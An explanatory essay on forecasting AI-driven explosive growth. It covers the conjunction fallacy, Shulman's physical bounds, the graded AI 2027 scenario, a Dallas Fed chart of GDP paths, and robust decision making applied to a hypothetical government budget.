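An economy that doubled every two months would run out of sunlight or room for waste heat long before the end of the third year, so the figure in the top row only shows how soon a limit would matter. Small changes in the doubling time also have a large effect on projected output. Binder estimates that an automated economy that reinvested everything would double every 9 to 14 months. If it could keep this up for ten years, output would rise about 10,000-fold with a 9-month doubling time and 380-fold with a 14-month one.

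### Why a detailed story seems likelier than it is

Every detail gives a scenario another way to be wrong. If a scenario contains ten independent claims, each with an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. Claims in a careful scenario usually support each other, so the real figure is higher. Cheap robots, for example, would make both rapid factory building and cheap housing more likely. But a whole scenario can never be more likely than its least likely claim.

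People often judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) called this error the conjunction fallacy. In the paper's best-known experiment, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice. When asked which was more probable, 85 percent chose "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" over "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

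Some students might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman therefore asked another group to rate each statement separately on a scale from 1 to 9, and 82 percent still rated the combination higher. Training in statistics helped, but 36 percent of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the same mistake. Doctors also made it in their own field. When they judged which symptoms a patient was likely to have, they ranked a rare symptom combined with a common one above the rare symptom alone in 91 percent of cases.

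Two experiments from 1982 are closer to economic forecasting. In one, students estimated the chance of a flood. In the other, 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, estimated the chance of political and economic events. In each experiment, one group saw only the outcome, while another saw the same outcome with a possible cause.

| Outcome in 1983 | Estimate for the outcome alone | Added cause | Estimate for both together |
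|---|---|---|---|
| A North American flood drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | Californian earthquake | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | Russian invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |

The forecasters, many of whom used scenarios in their work, thought a diplomatic break following an invasion was over three times as likely as a diplomatic break for any reason. The blog essay *Conjunction Fallacy* suggests counting the details your favourite futurist adds to each prediction.

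Adding detail can make a scenario of explosive growth sound more plausible. "US growth reaches 15 percent by 2035" may sound far-fetched, while "China mass-produces robots, the United States responds with a crash programme, and US growth reaches 15 percent by 2035" sounds plausible. The longer version is necessarily less likely, because it requires the same growth and two other events. The same is true of stories in which growth disappoints, such as one where a crash in AI shares leads to strict regulation and a decade of weak growth.

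Tversky and Kahneman also warn that people overrate outcomes that need a chain of likely steps and underrate outcomes that could come about in many unlikely ways. Clancy's "billion little bottlenecks" could slow growth in many such ways, so his argument probably deserves more weight than readers are inclined to give it. But the bias could also mislead skeptics, because if there are several routes to explosive growth, refuting the best-known one leaves the others open.

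Asking about numbers of cases is a partial remedy, because people make far fewer of these errors when they picture a hundred people than when they judge a single probability. A reader of a growth scenario could ask in how many of a hundred possible futures growth passes 10 percent a year, and in how many of those it happens in the way described. Tversky and Kahneman think scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help set bounds on its probability, but can be highly misleading as the main way of estimating that probability.

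### What working through a premise can reveal

Writing out the details forces an author to check that they fit together. The research firm Citrini published a scenario in which AI causes a deflationary recession with collapsing wage growth, while productivity surges and GDP in current dollars grows by 5 to 10 percent a year. *Will AI Lead to a Productivity Boom*, a commentary from the investment firm Carson Group, objects that these details contradict each other. If prices are falling and people still spend 5 percent more on output each year, real output must be growing by more than 5 percent, which is not a recession. Citrini had said the scenario was not its main forecast, but a contradiction is a problem even in a scenario about an unlikely risk.

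Shulman applies the same kind of check to the argument that things machines cannot make more of, such as the original *Mona Lisa*, would come to dominate spending and stop growth. Suppose such things make up 1 percent of spending today and their supply never rises. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, they reach 99 percent of spending only after machine-made output has risen almost 10,000-fold, and by then total output is 99 times today's. So anyone who predicts that scarce goods will dominate spending is also predicting enormous growth, unless those goods start with a large share of spending.

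Working through a premise can also show which limit would matter first. Shulman looked for processes that take a fixed amount of time however many workers and machines are available. Pregnancy is the classic example, since adding more women does not shorten it. Human gestation and childhood did not hold the economy back when technology took a thousand years to double output, but they did once it could double output in 20 years. A factory might similarly have to wait for a crystal to grow or for metal to cool.

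Such a delay matters more when the economy grows faster. Suppose every new factory needs a crystal that takes 100 days to grow. If the economy doubles every year, manufacturers need to start 21 percent more crystals than they need today so that enough are ready in 100 days. If it doubles every month, they need to start almost ten times as many. Wiblin points out that manufacturers could grow many crystals at once or find a faster material. Shulman thinks parallel experiments and simulations would also speed up most chemistry and materials research, and says he has not found a good candidate for a process that would stop fast growth. His failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists, because the people most likely to know of one are engineers in particular industries.

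Detailed scenarios also suggest early signs of change. For example, pay for manual work might rise relative to pay for office work well before robot factories become common. In 2023 the chip maker TSMC said that AI chips brought in 6 percent of its revenue and that it expected this share to reach the teens within five years. Shulman expected a larger share. Anyone can check these forecasts against the company's accounts, unlike a claim about the economy of 2060.

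### Preparing before the evidence is complete

Shulman works out the details mainly to learn how much time people would have to influence what happens. If AI took 20 years to go from a small part of economic and scientific activity to nearly all of it, governments could watch, argue and correct their mistakes. If it took two years, they would mostly have to rely on what they had prepared beforehand.

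He gives the example of regulating advanced AI. If the capabilities of AI software went from doubling every year to doubling every month, a government that waited until the danger was obvious might have no time to respond. Governments could track where powerful chips are, so that they can restrict the chips' use later if the evidence calls for it. The necessary tracking systems, inspections and treaties would take years to set up, so he recommends starting early and deciding later whether to impose restrictions.

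Shulman's advice to smaller countries also comes from working through the economic consequences of AI. AI developers now depend on the Netherlands for ASML's chip-printing machines, but the Dutch would have much less to bargain with if AI gave the United States a huge lead. Shulman therefore thinks they should seek assurances now, perhaps in treaties, that the leading power will share the benefits and will not claim the oceans or space for itself. He also wants the Dutch to be able to check how American AI systems behave, though he admits this may be technically very hard.

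Some of this advice depends much more on his scenario than the rest does. Knowing where powerful chips are could be useful even if growth never passes 4 percent a year, because AI could still help people build weapons or attack computer networks. A treaty to divide up the solar system would be useful only if something like his scenario came true.

### Granting advanced AI and then assuming it away

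Shulman thinks most economists who reject explosive growth have not done this exercise. He says they often accept the premise that AI can do any job, then assume that some jobs still need people. Others, he says, imagine something close to today's systems instead. When he points this out, some answer that AI that capable is too different from current technology to be interesting. He replies that it is not economists' place to rule out a technology on the grounds that its economic effects would be very large.

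The survey by Karger and his colleagues gives this charge some support, since the median economist expected most adults to have or want a job in 2050 even if AI progress was rapid. But that scenario, as worded, allowed for human work.

We can use numbers to test such an answer. For example, Shulman reports hearing people suggest that having a billion times as many scientists might raise growth from 4 to 6 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues' figure of 0.32 for returns to research implies that a billion times the research effort would eventually improve technology about 760-fold. At two extra percentage points a year, that improvement would take about 335 years. Research could respond that slowly, perhaps because experiments take time, but someone who believes this should say what causes the delay.

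The same standard applies to Shulman. An economist can accept that AI could do any human job and still doubt, without dodging the question, that a computer could match the brain on 20 watts of power or that governments would allow factories to cover whole regions. Shulman is right to criticize people who claim to accept a premise and then reason as if it were false, but this criticism does not show that his own premises are likely.

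### A bound, a story and a chart

Writers on AI and growth handle detail very differently. Shulman estimates how large an economy could become if certain conditions hold. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, tells a story with dates. Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas charted possible paths for US GDP per person.

| | Shulman's bounds | *AI 2027* | Dallas Fed chart |
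|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | machines as capable and efficient as living things | state of AI in early 2025 | US GDP per person since 1870 |
| What it describes | how large the economy could become | events from 2025 to the end of 2027 | four paths to 2050 |
| How to check it | physics and engineering | compare each prediction with events | compare GDP with the lines |
| Likely misreading | a limit is a forecast | events must happen in this order | all four paths are equally likely |

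Shulman's form of forecast needs the fewest claims. His figure of a million watts of power per person, for example, does not depend on which company leads in AI or who wins an election. But the forecast is also hard to prove wrong, because if growth is still 3 percent in 2050, he could say that the conditions have not been met yet. Such bounds can help rule out ideas, such as that a shortage of sunlight will soon stop growth, but they tell people little about what to expect in their lifetimes.

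*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario in which a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own programming and then develops superintelligent AI during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, wrote an earlier scenario called "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's post *Introducing AI 2027* describes the earlier scenario as remarkably accurate but lists some misses. For example, Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. His record is impressive, though people pay more attention to an author whose scenario turned out well than to the many whose scenarios did not.

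Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as the new scenario had predicted, and that most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule.

| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue of $18 billion | about $20 billion |
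| Leading company worth $500 billion in June | reached by October |
| Leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months ahead |

A scenario's author has to make many choices when grading it. The 65 percent comes from averaging categories such as revenue and computing power. Averaging the separate predictions instead gives 75 percent, and their median is 84 percent. Lifland and Kokotajlo trust these two figures less because nearly half of the predictions concern computing power. Progress on the length of programming task that AI can complete was either 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace. The lower figure uses the originally published graph, which contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo also point out that some predictions were easy because they were already true when the scenario was published.

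AI Futures Project uses the grade to adjust its forecast. *AI 2027* was published about 21 months before the start of 2027. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, those 21 months become 32, so the change that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo move it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. At 84 percent of the predicted pace, without that allowance, it would start in about May 2027.

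This is a sensible way to use a story with dates, because it lets us learn from failed predictions. But it assumes that reality follows the same story, only more slowly. The race between companies was much closer than predicted, so what happened differed, not just when. A story about one company far ahead may be a poor guide to politics when several companies are level. And the 2025 predictions were about AI systems and the companies that make them, so their accuracy would be only weak evidence about the growth of the whole economy.

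The Dallas Fed chart contains far less detail. In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (June 2025), Wynne and Derr chart US GDP per person from 1870 and extend it to 2050 along four paths. The first follows the historical trend of 1.9 percent growth a year. In the second, AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth for a decade, which leaves GDP per person about 3 percent above the trend in 2050. The third shows a "benign" singularity, in which machines produce everything and income shoots up. The fourth falls to zero because AI has caused human extinction.

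In *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, Richey criticises the bank for drawing the two extreme lines in its chart without any model behind them. But Wynne and Derr call both lines hypothetical and say that little evidence supports giving either much weight. Presenting the exact shape of a singularity as known would have been worse.

The gap in the middle of the chart is a more serious weakness. On the two ordinary paths, Americans are 63 and 68 percent richer by 2050, and the next line up rises without limit. Growth of 5 or 10 percent a year would fall between them, and much of the disagreement between economists and AI companies is about growth in that range. The chart shows clearly that reasonable people have discussed very different futures, but it doesn't help anyone tell early on which path the economy is taking.

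### Planning for many futures

Governments have to act before forecasters agree, and RAND researchers have developed methods for making decisions under this kind of deep uncertainty. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) argue that any single story about the distant future, or any small set of stories, is bound to be wrong. They suggest that planners ask which actions today would serve people's interests in many possible futures, instead of asking what the future will bring.

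In their method, robust decision making, a computer combines different assumptions to produce hundreds or even millions of futures and calculates how each policy would perform in each one. Planners then look for a robust policy, one that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives in most of the futures, even if it is the best choice in none of them. Computers are good at following long chains of consequences and finding cases where a favourite policy fails, but people are better at thinking of new policies to test.

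Planners sort the problem into four parts:

- uncertainties that they do not control, such as how capable AI becomes
- policy levers, meaning the actions they could take now
- relationships that connect actions and uncertainties to results
- measures of success, which different groups may weigh differently.

Lempert and colleagues tried the method on economic development and environmental damage over the 21st century. They found no fixed policy was robust. A large immediate effort to cut pollution did badly in some futures, and doing little did badly in others. A policy with a "safety valve" did better because it changed with the circumstances. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) explains that such a valve ensures emissions fall but keeps the cost from rising too high.

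The method still requires judgement. Someone has to choose which futures to include, and a possibility that nobody thought of will be missing from all million of them. Planners also have to decide how badly a policy can do before it counts as a failure. But they can agree on a policy without first agreeing on the chance of explosive growth, which makes the method a good fit for this dispute.

### A budget for four futures

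Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) reports that a surge in productivity with full employment would keep US government debt at about 100 percent of GDP in 2035. If many people left the labour force and received about $5,500 a year in support, debt would rise to around 108 percent. Budget planners therefore need to know who will earn the income as well as how fast the economy will grow.

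Suppose a country's GDP is 100 and its government spends 30. Workers receive 60 percent of all income, and the government pays for everything with a 50 percent tax on wages. Over the next ten years, growth could be 2 or 10 percent a year, and workers' share of income could stay at 60 percent or fall to 45, which makes four possible scenarios.

The government considers three plans. A cautious plan raises spending by 2 percent a year, and a confident plan raises it by 10 percent a year in expectation of an AI boom. An adjustable plan also raises spending by 2 percent a year, but if wages fall below 55 percent of all income, the tax automatically extends to income from capital so that revenue stays at 30 percent of GDP. The government then pays out any surplus equally to all citizens. The table shows the budget balance after ten years as a percentage of GDP.

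| Plan | 2% growth, wages 60% | 2% growth, wages 45% | 10% growth, wages 60% | 10% growth, wages 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | −7.5 | +15.9 | +8.4 |
| Confident | −33.8 | −41.3 | 0 | −7.5 |
| Adjustable | 0 | 0 | 0, after paying out 15.9 | 0, after paying out 15.9 |

The confident plan is disastrous if growth stays at 2 percent, so even someone who thinks a boom is likely has good reason to avoid it. The cautious plan fails in only one of the four futures, when AI takes over work without raising growth. The adjustable plan avoids a deficit in all four. In both fast-growth futures, it also pays each citizen about 41 percent of today's GDP per person every year.

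An analyst would next look for futures in which the adjustable plan fails, for example because a tax on capital discourages investment. In the future where growth is 10 percent and wages fall to 45 percent of income, the adjustable plan raises more money than a tax on wages alone unless the capital tax pushes growth below 6.9 percent. If the tax cuts growth from 2 percent to 1 percent, the plan runs a deficit of 3.1 percent of GDP, compared with 7.5 percent under the cautious plan. It would therefore be most useful to study how strongly investors respond to such a tax and whether they could move their machines abroad. A real analysis would follow the same steps but vary all these numbers thousands of times.

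The adjustable plan needs signposts, which are measurements planners can use to decide when to change course. Shenk suggests watching data on three questions that separate low forecasts from high ones: which jobs AI can automate, whether slow-moving institutions hold it back, and whether it can automate innovation. The thresholds in the next table are only examples.

| Question | What to measure | Reason to review the plan early |
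|---|---|---|
| Which jobs can AI automate? | workers' share of national income | falls by 2 points in two years |
| Do institutions hold it back? | share of firms' work done with AI | doubles within a year |
| Can it automate innovation? | speed of research at AI companies with and without AI | AI doubles the speed |
| Can machines replace physical work? | growth in electricity generation and robot output | power generation grows by 10% a year |

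Some signposts are hard to interpret. In a controlled trial by METR, a group that measures AI's abilities, experienced programmers took longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. AI Futures Project reports that Anthropic's technical staff later estimated in a survey that AI had doubled their coding speed. The tools had improved by then, but people are also poor judges of their own speed. Planners would learn more from repeating the same trial every year than from comparing a trial with a survey.

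A signpost also has to give enough warning. If a new tax law takes three years to pass and the economy doubles every two years, output will almost triple before the law takes effect. The adjustable plan avoids this delay because parliament passes the tax change in advance and the fall in wages triggers it. The trigger still depends on official income statistics, which agencies publish months late and often revise. A government that expected very fast growth might therefore prefer monthly payroll-tax receipts.
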